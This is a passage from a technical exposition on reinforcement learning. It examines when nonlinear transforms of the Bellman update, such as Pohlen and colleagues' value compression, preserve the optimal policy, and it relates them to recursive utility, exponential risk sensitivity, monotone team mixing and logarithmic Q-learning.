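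One direction has a short proof. If h is a straight line, the mean of aU + b is a times the mean of U, plus b, so applying h before or after taking the mean gives the same result. The step in Pohlen and colleagues' proof that required a deterministic environment therefore also holds in random ones, and h(Q*) is a fixed point. It is the only one because a certainty equivalent always lies between the lowest and highest outcomes, which keeps every learned value within the range of possible returns, where h is straight.

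For the other direction, suppose h is not straight on I. A continuous function that sends every midpoint to the midpoint of the two images is a straight line. So there must be two payoffs x and y in I for which

h( (x + y)/2 ) ≠ ½h(x) + ½h(y).

An even gamble between x and y then has a certainty equivalent c that differs from its mean m. As in the proof of Lindenberg's proposition, if the alternative is a sure payoff strictly between m and c, the agent chooses the worse option for any γ. The only new case is m < c, where the agent gambles although the sure payoff is better.

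The theorem is a special case of a classical one. The certainty equivalent h⁻¹(E[h(X)]) of equally likely outcomes is a quasi-arithmetic mean. A logarithm for h gives the geometric mean, and h(x) = x gives the arithmetic mean. *Multivariable generalizations of bivariate means via invariance* (2024) states that two such means agree on all inputs exactly when one of the functions is an affine transformation of the other. So h gives the arithmetic mean only if h is affine. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) traces most of the theory to the third chapter of Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya's book on inequalities.

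The classical theorem also shows that if a nonlinear function h changes the optimal policy, rescaling h cannot restore it. The functions h and 3h + 7 give every gamble the same certainty equivalent, so an agent makes the same choices with either.

A discontinuous h does not preserve the optimal policy in general either. Páles and Pasteczka (2024), in *Equality and comparison of generalized quasiarithmetic means*, extend the theory to strictly monotone functions that may have jumps. An example in *Equality problem for generalized quasiarithmetic means generated by discontinuous strictly monotonic functions* (2026) shows that two such functions can generate the same mean without being affine transformations of each other over the whole domain. But no function with a jump generates the ordinary mean. Suppose h jumps at p, and consider an even gamble between a payoff near p and some other payoff.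 Moving the first payoff from just below p to just above it changes the gamble's stored value by half the jump but hardly changes its mean. A sure payoff close to that mean will therefore be ranked incorrectly against one of the two versions of the gamble.

The theorem allows h to be nonlinear outside I. For example, a function that is linear from −100 to 100 and flattens beyond that is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy in any game whose returns stay within those limits. Pohlen and colleagues' h is nonlinear on every interval, so no range of returns gives it that guarantee.

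### A bound for a single environment

For h(Q*) to be a fixed point of T_h in a particular MDP, each target under Q* need only have a certainty equivalent equal to its mean. This holds in a deterministic environment, and also in one where transitions are random only between next states of equal value. If a coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms that are both worth 7, the target is constant and the Jensen gap is zero.

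When the Jensen gaps are not zero, the greedy policy is still optimal if they are small enough relative to the action gaps. Let Q° again be the learned values in original units. Let δ be the largest absolute one-step Jensen gap at the fixed point. Let Δ be the smallest action gap in any state, where the action gap is the difference in Q* between the best action and the best suboptimal action.

1. Q°(s,a) is the certainty equivalent of the target R + γ max Q°(s′,a′), and (TQ°)(s,a) is the mean of the same target. They differ by at most δ.
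2. Let e be the largest difference between Q° and Q*. Since T shrinks differences by a factor of γ and leaves Q* unchanged, TQ° differs from Q* by at most γe.
3. Together these give e ≤ δ + γe, so e ≤ δ/(1 − γ).
4. In the worst case the best action's value is too low by e and another's is too high by e. Their order survives if 2e < Δ.

The optimal policy is therefore safe whenever

δ < ½(1 − γ)Δ.

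This condition is strict when γ is close to 1. With Δ = 1 and γ = 0.99, every one-step gap must be below 0.005. By the small-risk formula, a state with a value of about 1,000 meets this condition only if the standard deviation of its targets is below about 5.7. With γ = 0.999, the standard deviation must be below about 1.8.

If h is concave and all targets are gains, no learned value is too high, so the factor of ½ disappears. The resulting condition, δ < (1 − γ)Δ, cannot be improved. Suppose one action leads to a stream that pays 10 or 0 with equal probability at every step forever, and another leads to a stream that always pays 4.995. With γ = 0.99, the streams are worth 500 and 499.5. The random stream's Jensen gap is about 0.0086 per step, which adds up to 0.86. The agent therefore values the random stream at 499.14 and chooses the sure one. It would choose correctly if the true difference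 were more than 0.86, which equals δ/(1 − γ).

The bound can also be read as a comparison between two MDPs. Q° is the exact solution of an MDP with the same transitions, in which each action's reward is lower by its Jensen gap. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that changing every reward by at most δ changes the value of any policy by at most δ/(1 − γ). The agent's policy is optimal for the altered rewards, so if every Jensen gap is at most δ, the policy loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ) under the true rewards, even when the agent chooses wrongly.

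Checking the condition directly requires knowing Δ, which depends on the unknown Q*. But the same argument holds with Q* and Q° swapped, so if the smallest action gap in Q° is larger than 2δ/(1 − γ), the greedy policy is optimal. A designer can estimate δ by expanding stored values and comparing them with the average uncompressed target, provided the agent visits each action often enough.

### Averaging before compressing

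The transform becomes safe for every strictly increasing h if the agent takes the mean first. The operator that does this is the full conjugate h∘T∘h⁻¹. It expands the stored table, applies the ordinary Bellman operator, and compresses the result:

Q(s,a) ← h( E[ R + γ max_a′ h⁻¹(Q(s′,a′)) ] ).

The expansion at the start of each round undoes the compression at the end of the previous one, as it did for T_h without randomness. The fixed point is h(Q*) in every MDP, so the agent correctly prefers the even chance of 10 to the sure 4.

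Only a planner that knows the probabilities can use this operator directly. A learner that sees only samples compresses each sampled target U to h(U), and the average of many such values approximates E[h(U)]. This gives an unbiased estimate of T_h, whereas the full conjugate requires h(E[U]).

Unless h is affine, no function φ of a single sampled target U is an unbiased estimate of h(E[U]) for every distribution of U. Such a φ would have to satisfy E[φ(U)] = h(E[U]). When U always equals x, this reduces to φ(x) = h(x), so φ must be h. The condition then becomes E[h(U)] = h(E[U]) for every distribution of U, which holds only if h is affine.

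Using a larger fixed number of samples does not remove the bias entirely either. Suppose a gamble pays 10 with probability p and nothing otherwise. The mean of any function of n independent outcomes is a polynomial in p of degree at most n. The desired quantity, h(10p), contains a square root and is not a polynomial, so no such function is an unbiased estimator of it for every p.

Averaging more samples before compressing them reduces the bias. With two independent outcomes of the even gamble, the mean stored value rises from 1.208 to 1.354, which exceeds the stored value of the sure 4. But this requires two draws from the same state and action, and an agent playing a game usually gets only one before it moves on. Pohlen and colleagues compress a single sampled target per transition in their loss, so they estimate T_h. Their loss is also quadratic only for errors up to 1 and linear beyond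 that, so when targets are widely scattered, the network may not converge to their mean. Later algorithms use other methods to average before applying h.

### Valid transformations of the Bellman equation

Economists have asked more generally which rearrangements of the Bellman equation preserve the optimal policy. Ma and Stachurski (2019), in *Dynamic Programming Deconstructed*, start from the equation for state values,

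v(s) = max_a E[ R + γv(s′) ],

and split the calculation of E[ R + γv(s′) ] into two steps, W₀ followed by W₁. A third step, M, takes the maximum over actions. The original equation runs through the cycle from v: first W₀, then W₁, then M. A transformed equation runs through the same cycle but starts after W₀, so it stores the intermediate result instead of v.

Their main theorem applies when the steps W₀ and W₁ are both monotone, meaning that raising the input never lowers the output. If either equation then characterizes the best achievable values, so does the other, and the two have the same optimal policies. The transformed iteration also converges at the same rate, because the results of either cycle convert directly into those of the other.

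Q-learning's equation is the case where W₀ computes E[ R + γv(s′) ] and W₁ is the identity. The full conjugate also fits, with W₀ computing h(E[ R + γv(s′) ]) and W₁ applying h⁻¹. Both are monotone, so the theorem guarantees the optimal policy.

For T_h, W₀ computes E[ h(R + γv(s′)) ] and W₁ again applies h⁻¹. Both are monotone too, but together they return the certainty equivalent of R + γv(s′) rather than its mean. T_h is therefore a valid transformation of a different Bellman equation in which certainty equivalents replace means.

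The monotonicity condition rules out some natural splits. Ma and Stachurski consider a risk-averse agent whose equation contains the logarithm of a mean of exponentials. One natural split stores the mean of exp(−θv(s′)), for some constant θ > 0, and leaves the logarithm for the second step. Together the two steps give the original equation, but in each step larger inputs give smaller outputs, so the theorem does not apply. For splits that are not monotone, Ma and Stachurski construct problems where the true optimal values solve the original equation but the best transformed values do not solve the transformed one.

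The valid transformations have practical uses. In a model of household bankruptcy, storing expected future values shrinks the table from five variables to three. *Unbounded Dynamic Programming via the Q-Transform* (Ma, Stachurski and Toda, 2021) uses a similar rearrangement for saving problems in which consuming nothing has a utility of minus infinity. State values are then unbounded, so the standard convergence proof fails for them, but it works for expected future values, which are bounded under a mild condition on income. In both cases the program still averages the original values, and the transformation only changes which intermediate result it stores.

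### Convergence is a separate question

An update can converge reliably to the wrong answer, as it does with power discounting, the square-root-like treatment of the next state's value in the previous section. van Hasselt and colleagues prove that a nonlinear discount gives a contraction if it shrinks every difference between values by at least some fixed factor below 1. Power discounting meets this condition with factor γ, so it has a unique solution for every γ below 1, but that solution still misranks their gamble.

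For T_h, Pohlen and colleagues prove a similar result. Let L be the steepest slope of h and L′ the steepest slope of h⁻¹. T_h is a contraction, even in random environments, if

γ < 1/(L × L′).

Their h has L = 0.51, reached at zero, and L′ = 100, approached at very large values. The limit on γ is therefore 1/51, or about 0.02, but they trained with γ = 0.999. They acknowledge that this is outside the proven range and leave the matter to future work.

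Their agent may still converge despite this mismatch, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The condition also combines two worst cases that rarely occur together. The inverse of h is steepest when the next state's value is huge, and h is steepest when the target is near zero. Both happen at once only if a large immediate loss almost cancels a large future value.

Without losses this cannot happen, and a sharper argument covers every γ below 1. If the next state has value x ≥ 0 and the reward is r ≥ 0, a small change in the stored value of the next state changes the compressed target by a factor of

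γ h′(r + γx) / h′(x).

Since h′ falls as its input grows, this factor is largest at r = 0. There the square-root part contributes a ratio of γ√((1 + x)/(1 + γx)), which is always below √γ, and the linear part contributes γ. So for any tables of non-negative values, T_h multiplies the differences between them by at most √γ. At γ = 0.999 this bound is 0.9995, so convergence may be slow, but T_h still converges to a unique fixed point. By symmetry, the same holds when all rewards are losses or zero.

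When rewards can be positive or negative, T_h can have more than one fixed point. Suppose a state has one action that, with equal probability, either gives a reward of −99.9 and leaves the agent where it is, or gives a reward of 320 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.999, the true value is 219.9, but T_h has three fixed points, which convert back to about 52.5, 100 and 193.6. Repeated updates converge to the lowest fixed point if the starting value is below about 100, and to the highest if it is above.

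An agent's starting values can determine which action it learns to take. If a second action stops for a guaranteed 80, an agent that starts with all values at zero learns that stopping is worth 80 and gambling 70.6, so it stops. An agent that starts with values of 320 settles at 193.6 for the gamble and correctly takes it. Both agents have converged under the same operator in the same environment. The error bound above holds at each fixed point, but with a different δ.

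The affine theorem still holds. The sure 4 beats the 50% chance of 10 at any γ, including values below 0.02, where the contraction proof applies.

### Lowering only the worse actions

Some updates change the action-values substantially and still keep the optimum. The operators in Bellemare and colleagues' paper on the action gap make bad actions look worse than they are, so that estimation errors are less likely to promote them. Their theorem covers any operator T′ for which some constant α, at least 0 and below 1, satisfies

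TQ(s,a) − α[ V(s) − Q(s,a) ] ≤ T′Q(s,a) ≤ TQ(s,a)

for every table Q, where V(s) is the highest value in the state. Repeated updates then bring the top value in each state to its true optimal level, keep every suboptimal action strictly below it, and leave the action gaps at least as large as before.

Unlike such operators, T_h can violate the left-hand inequality. In the original units, T_h returns TQ minus the Jensen gap, which satisfies the right-hand inequality for gains and a concave h. But the left-hand inequality allows no reduction for the action that currently ranks first, since V(s) − Q(s,a) is zero there, and T_h lowers that action's value too if its outcome is risky.

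In the cake example, the action gap was 0.1. One of these operators, the consistent Bellman operator, assumes that if an action leaves the agent in the same state, the agent will repeat it. This lowers the value of eating cake from −0.1 to about −0.18 and leaves abstaining at 0. Another, advantage learning, lowers action-values by as much as the left-hand inequality allows. At its fixed point, every action gap is 1/(1 − α) times as large, so α = ½ doubles the gap in the cake example to 0.2.

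The proof does not require the operator to be a contraction. One operator in the family, the "lazy" operator, updates a value only when this would affect the greedy policy. It can have many fixed points, all of which give an optimal policy. Multiple fixed points are therefore a problem for T_h only because they can imply different best actions.

Advantage learning scored significantly higher than DQN on 37 of 60 Atari games and lower on one, in runs that randomly repeated the agent's previous action. In a separate set of runs, which trained for longer, the median improvement was 8.4%.

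Bellemare and colleagues left open whether weaker conditions would also preserve the optimal policy. In *A Family of Robust Stochastic Operators for Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Squillante and Wu (2018) replace α with a new random number at each iteration. They prove that this preserves the optimal policy with probability 1 as long as the mean of the draws does not exceed 1, even if individual draws do.

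### Potential-based shaping as a straight line in each state

Potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward, also changes the action-values but preserves the optimal policy, as Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999. *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization* (Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) restates the theorem and extends it to stochastic policies.

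*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) derives the effect on the action-values from the Bellman equation: each Q*(s,a) shifts by −Φ(s).

Shaping is a transformed Bellman operator with a different h for each state, h_s(x) = x − Φ(s). The agent adds Φ(s′) to the next state's stored value to undo the transformation, forms the ordinary target, and then subtracts Φ(s). Each h_s is affine, so it commutes with the expectation, and the update preserves the optimal policy in stochastic environments for the same reason as in the affine theorem. The slopes could also differ between states, provided they are positive and the agent always inverts a stored value using the function for the state it came from.

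### Monotone mixing in teams

The third method related to T_h applies a monotone function to several values at once. Members of a team often have to act separately, each on its own observations. *QMIX* (2018) gives each agent a utility for each of its own actions and combines the utilities into a value for the joint action. The combining function never decreases when one agent's utility rises, so the estimated joint value is highest when every agent takes its highest-utility action. In *QTRAN*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2019) call this agreement between individual and joint choices Individual-Global-Max and note that monotone mixing is sufficient for it but not necessary.

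The mixing function acts on finished utilities, and QMIX averages its targets without compressing them, so there is no Jensen gap. The weakness is that the function cannot represent every payoff table. Each agent must rank its own actions in the same order whatever the others do. In this game from Son and colleagues, two agents choose at the same time and share the payoff:

| Agent 1 \ Agent 2 | A | B | C |
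| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| B | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −12 | 0 | 0 |

Action A is the best reply to A and the worst reply to B or C, so no monotone mixture fits the payoff table exactly. *Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) studies an ideal QMIX that finds the monotone table with the smallest total squared error over all nine entries. The table it reports has −12 instead of 8 in the top left corner and every other entry correct, so the team chooses a joint action with a payoff of 0 and misses the 8.

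That table has a squared error of 20² = 400 and is not the best fit. A table with 8 in the corner and −6 everywhere else is also monotone, has an error of 8 × 36 = 288, and gives the right choice. The best fit can still give the wrong choice, though, if the four zeros in the game are replaced with ones. The best monotone fit then puts −8 in the corner and in the four cells that were −12, with an error of 320, while the best fit that gives the corner the highest value has an error of 338. The team therefore gets 1 when it could have had 8, even though nothing in the game is random.

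Son and colleagues found that trained QMIX networks missed the best joint action even on the original table, where the ideal fit would succeed. *QR-MIX* (Hu, Harding and colleagues, 2021) reports the same failure with 12 in the corner instead of 8, when the agents explored with 20% random actions. This is probably because training weights each joint action by how often the agents take it, as Rashid and colleagues point out. Once the agents favour B and C, the corner contributes little to the error. Rashid and colleagues therefore give less weight to errors on joint actions whose values the mixture does not underestimate. They prove that with a small enough weight, the ideal fit chooses the right joint action for any payoff table.

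## What a transformed agent optimises instead

An agent trained with T_h solves a well-defined problem, but it is not the original one. Let V°(s) be the highest learned value in state s, converted back to the original units. At the fixed point of T_h, the converted action-values satisfy

Q°(s,a) = CE( R + γV°(s′) ) = h⁻¹( E[ h( R + γV°(s′) ) ] ).

This is the ordinary Bellman equation with a certainty equivalent in place of the mean. V°(s′) is itself a certainty equivalent of whatever follows s′, so the agent applies its attitude to risk at every step. It is cautious where h is concave and risk-seeking where h is convex.

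### A gap at every step

Suppose a game has ten coin tosses, each paying 10 or nothing, with no choices for the agent and γ = 1. The mean total is 50. Under the running example h(x) = √(x+1) − 1, the last toss is worth 3.66. With two tosses left, the target is 13.66 or 3.66, which has a certainty equivalent of 7.96. Working back through all ten tosses gives a value of 46.0.

Now suppose all ten coins land in a single step and the agent receives the total as one reward. T_h then applies h only once, and the value is 48.6. The total has the same distribution in both games, but the agent would choose a sure 47 over the ten separate tosses and not over the single step.

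The difference grows with the number of coins. In the one-step game, the variance and mean of the total grow together, so by the small-risk formula the Jensen gap stays near 1.25. In the sequential game, each toss adds its own gap, and the sum of these gaps grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of tosses. Dividing the same task into finer time steps can therefore change what the agent optimises.

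### Recursive utility

Economists have used objectives of this form for decades. *Recursive Utility with Investment Gains and Losses* (2021) traces them to Kreps and Porteus (1978). The utility of a stream of consumption C₁, C₂, … follows a recursion,

U_t = H( C_t, CE_t(U_{t+1}) ),

where CE_t is a certainty equivalent given what the person knows at time t, and the function H, the aggregator, combines it with current consumption. The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) allows a wide choice of certainty equivalents. They need only leave sure amounts unchanged and never fall when outcomes improve, so the ordinary mean qualifies, and so does a quantile such as the median.

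The square root belongs to a standard family, h(x) = xˢ, which *Uniqueness of Recursive Utility with Unbounded Consumption and Non-Expected Utility* (2026) calls the Kreps–Porteus case. Here 1 − s is the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which measures how strongly a person dislikes risks proportional to their wealth. The coefficient is ½ for a plain square root. For the running example it is x/(2(x+1)), which starts at zero and approaches ½ as x grows.

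T_h differs from the economists' recursion in one respect. It puts the reward inside the certainty equivalent, whereas they keep current consumption outside. Suppose an action pays a sure 100 and leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or one worth nothing. With γ = 1, the action's value under T_h is 104.94. If the 100 arrives one step before the coin toss instead, the value is 100 + 3.66 = 103.66, even though the possible totals and their probabilities are the same.

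*On the Bellman equation in recursive stochastic dynamic programming* (2026) proves, without relying on a contraction, that the operator for recursive utility has a unique fixed point in a class of MDPs. The operator, T′, is monotone and strongly subhomogeneous, which means roughly that scaling all the next values down by a factor λ < 1 scales the output down by less. Suppose v and w were two different positive fixed points, named so that v is below w somewhere. The largest λ for which λw ≤ v everywhere is then less than 1. Applying the operator gives v = T′v ≥ T′(λw) > λT′w = λw, so a larger λ would also work, which is a contradiction. The argument needs positive values, whereas the earlier example in which T_h has three fixed points mixes gains with losses.

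van Hasselt and colleagues consider a still wider family,

v(s) = E[ f( R, v(s′) ) ],

which covers T_h when f(r,v) = h(r + γh⁻¹(v)). They stress that the values then depend on the chosen f, just as ordinary values depend on γ. One member of the family models how people discount delayed rewards:

v(s) = E[ (R + v(s′)) / (1 + k v(s′)) ].

For a single delayed reward of 1, this recursion gives hyperbolic discounting. The function was chosen to describe impatience, but it also makes the agent risk-averse. With k = 1 and no immediate reward, a next state worth 1 for certain has a value of 0.5 now, while an even chance of a state worth 2 or 0 has a value of 0.33.

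### The expected utility of the whole return

An agent trained with T_h maximises E[h(G)], the expected utility of the return, when an episode has only one reward, but it can optimise a different objective when there is more than one.

Suppose an agent has already earned 100 points and faces the usual choice between a sure 4 and an even chance of 10 or nothing, with γ = 1. An agent that maximises expected utility compares final totals. Before 1 is subtracted from each, the sure 4 gives √105 = 10.247 and the gamble gives ½(√111 + √101) = 10.293, so the agent gambles. The recursive agent values only future rewards. It compares √5 = 2.236 with ½(√11 + √1) = 2.158 and takes the 4, as it would have done with no points at all.

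The expected-utility agent does not need as many as 100 points to change its mind. Writing w for the points already earned, it is indifferent when

√(w+5) = ½( √(w+11) + √(w+1) ),

which has the solution w = 1.25. Above that it gambles.

The recursive agent does respond to future rewards. If both actions lead to a state worth a further 100, its targets are 104 for the sure option and 110 or 100 for the gamble, so it gambles too.

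| Extra 100 points | Expected return | T_h | Expected utility of the return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Gamble | Sure 4 | Sure 4 |
| Earned before the choice | Gamble | Sure 4 | Gamble |
| Certain to follow the choice | Gamble | Gamble | Gamble |

The middle row also shows why an expected-utility agent needs to remember its score. Suppose it reaches the choice with either 0 or 100 points, with equal probability. The certainty equivalent of its total is 37.96 if it always takes the 4 and 37.76 if it always gambles. Taking the 4 when it has 0 points and gambling when it has 100 raises this to 38.24. A policy that depends only on the current state of the environment cannot do this, because the state is the same in both cases.

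### Accumulated reward as part of the state

The solution is to add the running total to the state. Bäuerle and Rieder, in *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, work this out for general increasing utilities. Let V_n(s,y) be the best expected utility with n steps left, in state s, with y points earned so far. Then, for rewards without discounting,

V₀(s,y) = h(y), V_n(s,y) = max_a E[ V_{n−1}(s′, y + R) ].

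Every step now takes an ordinary mean, and h appears only once, at the end. In effect, this is a standard MDP whose reward is zero until the last step and then h of the total, so all the usual theory applies.

This requires a much larger table. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) gives a bound on its size. The paper studies agents that collect d kinds of reward at once, such as fares from d groups of taxi passengers, and want to maximise the expected value of a nonlinear function W of the totals. If W is the product of two totals, a future of (1, 1) looks better on its own than a future of (10, 0). But for an agent that has already collected (0, 10), the first leads to a product of 11 and the second to 100.

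Their algorithm, Reward-Aware Value Iteration (RAVI), stores values for each combination of state, accumulated reward and remaining time. It rounds accumulated rewards down to multiples of a step size α to keep the table finite. With S states, A actions and T time steps, the running time is proportional to S²A(T/α)ᵈ. They prove that the policy comes within ε of the best expected W if α is small enough relative to the smoothness of W. For a single reward between 0 and 1 per step, the running example h, 100 steps and ε = 0.1, their formula gives α = 0.002, or about 50,000 reward levels. The running time is manageable for one kind of reward but grows exponentially with the number of kinds, d.

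In practice, a much coarser grid was often enough. With α = 1, as large as the biggest single reward the theory allows, RAVI scored 2.31 on a taxi task with five passenger groups, where W was the geometric mean of the totals. The best of four other methods scored 1.18, and a fixed weighted sum of the rewards scored zero. But with two groups and W equal to the smaller total, RAVI scored 3.00, while a method that switched between two policies scored 4.07. The coarse grid is a likely cause, since the guarantee does not cover it. The test environments were deterministic, so the results show that a nonlinear objective can require memory even when there is no risk.

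### Why exponential utility is special

For one family of curves, the recursive objective and the expected utility of the return are the same when γ = 1. Let h(x) = 1 − exp(−λx) with λ > 0, which is concave. Its certainty equivalent is

CE(X) = −(1/λ) ln E[ exp(−λX) ].

Adding a constant c to X multiplies the mean inside the logarithm by exp(−λc), so the certainty equivalent rises by exactly c. With λ = 0.1, the even chance of 10 or nothing is worth 3.80. Adding 100 points raises this to 103.80, so the agent takes the sure 4 in every row of the table above.

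The two objectives coincide because the exponential of a sum is a product:

exp(−λQ°(s,a)) = E[ exp(−λR) exp(−λV°(s′)) ].

Expanding V°(s′) recursively to the end of the episode leaves the mean of exp(−λG). The ten coin tosses are therefore worth 38.0 whether they happen one at a time or all at once. The reward accumulated so far multiplies this mean by the same factor for every option, so the agent doesn't need to track it.

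Howard and Matheson's 1972 paper *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* builds on this property and maximises the certainty equivalent of reward under constant risk sensitivity. The overview *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* describes it as the first work in the field and notes that "risk-sensitive" has often meant exponential utility since.

Bäuerle and Rieder illustrate constant risk sensitivity with a casino game. A gambler wins each game with probability 0.6 and chooses how much to stake at even odds. A risk-neutral gambler stakes everything. A gambler with a square-root utility stakes about 38% of their capital each time, so their bets grow with their wealth. A gambler with an exponential utility and λ = 0.1 stakes about 2 units whether they have 10 or 10,000, provided they can borrow when they have less than the stake.

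The exponential backup also converges for every γ below 1. Suppose two tables of next-state values differ by at most d. Raising every next-state value by d raises every target, and the certainty equivalent, by exactly γd. The certainty equivalent also never falls when outcomes improve, so the two updated tables differ by at most γd. These two properties are Blackwell's conditions, which Ma and colleagues use for ordinary expected values. The square root lacks the first property, since adding 100 to the chance of 10 or nothing raises its certainty equivalent by about 101.3, so T_h needed separate arguments.

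The same proof works for other risk measures that shift one for one with added reward. The overview covers a large class of them, the optimized certainty equivalents. For a utility function u, the optimized certainty equivalent of X is the largest value of

η + E[ u(X − η) ]

over all constants η. One can think of η as an amount consumed today, before the outcome of the gamble is known. Adding c to X simply raises the best η by c. Mortensen and Talebi, in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, apply these measures recursively and characterise exactly which functions u give an objective that an agent can learn from samples.

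An exponential h is nevertheless a poor replacement for the square root in an Atari agent. With λ = 0.1, rewards of 100 and 5,000 have stored values of 0.99995 and 1, which are too close for a network to distinguish easily. Lowering λ to 0.0002 separates them, but then the ratio of 500 between rewards of 10 and 5,000 shrinks only to about 316, which is little compression. The raw exponentials can also underflow. With λ = 0.1, a return of 10,000 gives about 10⁻⁴³⁴, which double-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (Granados and Pacheco) reports that existing policy-gradient methods for this objective make high-variance, unstable updates, which has confined them to simple tasks.

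### What discounting breaks

When γ is below 1, the two objectives differ even for an exponential h. A return that starts t steps from now is scaled by γᵗ. For an agent that maximises the expected utility of the discounted return, this scaling has the same effect as replacing λ with λγᵗ. That agent therefore becomes less cautious over time and ends up almost risk-neutral, while the recursive agent applies the same λ at every step.

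With λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the expected-utility agent takes the sure 4 if the choice comes at the start or one step later, but gambles if it comes two or more steps in, even though the state and payoffs are the same. Its policy must therefore depend on the time step, though not on the reward accumulated so far. The recursive agent always takes the 4. Jaquette's 1976 paper *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes* showed that optimal policies for exponential utility need not be stationary over an infinite horizon.

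For a general utility, Bäuerle and Rieder add two variables to the state, the discounted total so far and the current discount factor. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, manage with one for some utilities. They call it the stock. After each step the agent adds the reward to its stock c and divides by γ:

c′ = (c + r)/γ.

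The division keeps past rewards in the same units as future ones. At time t, the stock plus the remaining return equals γ⁻ᵗ times the sum of the initial stock and the whole return. The agent can therefore choose actions based on the stock and the remaining return, provided this common factor does not change its preferences.

They state exactly when it does not. For a utility f there must be a constant α, below 1 if γ is, such that

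f(γc) = αf(c) + (1 − α)f(0)

for every c. A square root satisfies this with α = √γ, and an exponential does not. The running example does not satisfy it either, because of the 1 under the root. But it is easy to repair: start with a stock of 1 and use a plain square root, extended symmetrically to negative numbers. The method then maximises E[√(1 + G)] in discounted tasks of finite length. For infinite horizons, the proof also requires f to have a bounded slope, and a square root is infinitely steep at zero.

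Without discounting, the condition always holds, so the method can optimise any expected utility over a finite horizon. Ávila Pires and colleagues also built a deep-learning agent on the same principles. By changing its initial stock, they got a single trained agent to reach a range of chosen final scores in Pong.

### Which objectives dynamic programming can optimise

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, ask which objectives an agent can optimise exactly by backward induction without adding anything to the state. They consider undiscounted, finite-horizon problems and objectives that assign a number to each return distribution. At each step, the planner keeps the full return distribution of the best action. They prove that, among continuous objectives, this method always gives an optimal policy only for the mean, the exponential utilities,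 and objectives that rank distributions in the same way as one of these.

The proof uses two requirements that come from the backward calculation. The first, independence, is that mixing two distributions with the same third one must not reverse their order. Otherwise the best choice in one state could depend on what would have happened in another. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that a continuous objective with this property ranks distributions by the mean of some function f of the return.

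The second is translation: adding the same constant to both returns must not reverse the order, because the planner chooses later actions without knowing what the agent will have earned by then. The square root fails here, since the sure 4 beats the gamble but 104 loses to the gamble plus 100. For f to pass, f(x + c) must rank gambles in the same way as f(x), which requires

f(x + c) = a(c)f(x) + b(c)

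for some a(c) > 0. If f is differentiable, then f′(x + c)/f′(x) depends only on c. So f′ is either constant, which gives the mean, or exponential.

T_h is a backward calculation with a square root, but it does not contradict the theorem. Its objective depends on how chance is spread over the steps, as the ten coin tosses show, so it is not a function of the distribution of returns. Adding the accumulated reward to the state does not contradict the theorem either, because the planner then has information it lacks under the theorem's assumptions. Marthe and colleagues make this second point and warn that such methods need much more computation in practice.

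For the exponential case, they present a form of Q-learning that averages exponentials of sampled targets and then takes a logarithm. This is the transformed update with an exponential h. Averaging after the transform introduces no error here, because the objective requires the mean of the transformed targets.

### Mistake or preference

Whether the change of objective is a mistake depends on what the agent was supposed to maximise. Someone who wants a cautious agent may regard T_h's choice of the sure 4 as correct. A recursive objective also has a practical advantage over the expected utility of the return. According to the overview, it has stationary optimal policies and satisfies the optimality principle, so the agent's plan for a later state is still its best plan when it gets there.

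Other researchers introduce nonlinear functions deliberately to get this kind of behaviour. The 2014 paper *Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning* applies a utility function to the temporal-difference error, the difference between the sampled target and the current estimate. With suitable functions, the agents reproduce features of human choice described by prospect theory, including different attitudes to risk for gains and losses. For example, suppose an agent gives positive errors half the weight of negative ones. Its estimate q for the even chance of 10 or nothing settles at 3.33, where ½(10 − q) = q, so the agent takes the sure 4. Unlike an agent trained with T_h, it would still take the 4 if a further 100 points were certain to follow either choice.

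T_h with the function of Pohlen and colleagues is not a good model of people, although the function also treats gains and losses differently. Prospect theory holds that people give too much weight to small probabilities, while T_h with this function gives too little weight to rare extreme outcomes. Few people would deliberately choose this attitude to risk, partly because it depends on the number of time steps and on whether a sure reward comes before or after a gamble.

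Pohlen and colleagues, however, introduced h to make learning easier, not to express an attitude to risk. Atari researchers usually compare agents by their average score over many episodes, and by that standard, turning down an average of 5 points for a sure 4 is a mistake.

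## Repair by separating two kinds of averaging

To avoid this mistake, an agent has to average an action's outcomes before compressing them, but it usually sees only one outcome at a time. Van Seijen and colleagues start by observing that the step size α controls two kinds of averaging. Targets for the same state and action vary randomly, and with small steps the estimate settles near their mean. Under function approximation, small steps also average over states that share parameters.

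Only the averaging over random outcomes has to happen in the original units, because doing it on the compressed scale introduces an error through Jensen's inequality. The averaging over states can happen on the compressed scale, where the network learns more easily. A network does both with the same updates, so they are hard to separate cleanly. Logarithmic Q-learning approximates the separation by using two step sizes.

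### Logarithmic Q-learning

The two step sizes are β_reg, for averaging in regular units, and β_log, for averaging on the logarithmic scale. Let Q̃ be the table of stored, compressed values. After taking action a in state s, receiving a reward r ≥ 0 and landing in s′, the agent does the following:

1. It expands the stored value of the action it took: Q = h⁻¹(Q̃(s,a)).
2. It forms the target in original units: U = r + γ max_a′ h⁻¹(Q̃(s′,a′)).
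3. It moves part of the way from Q to U, still in original units: Û = Q + β_reg(U − Q).
4. It compresses the result and moves the stored value towards it: Q̃(s,a) ← Q̃(s,a) + β_log( h(Û) − Q̃(s,a) ).

Only step 3 is new. If β_reg = 1, then Û = U and the agent is back to the sampled version of T_h.

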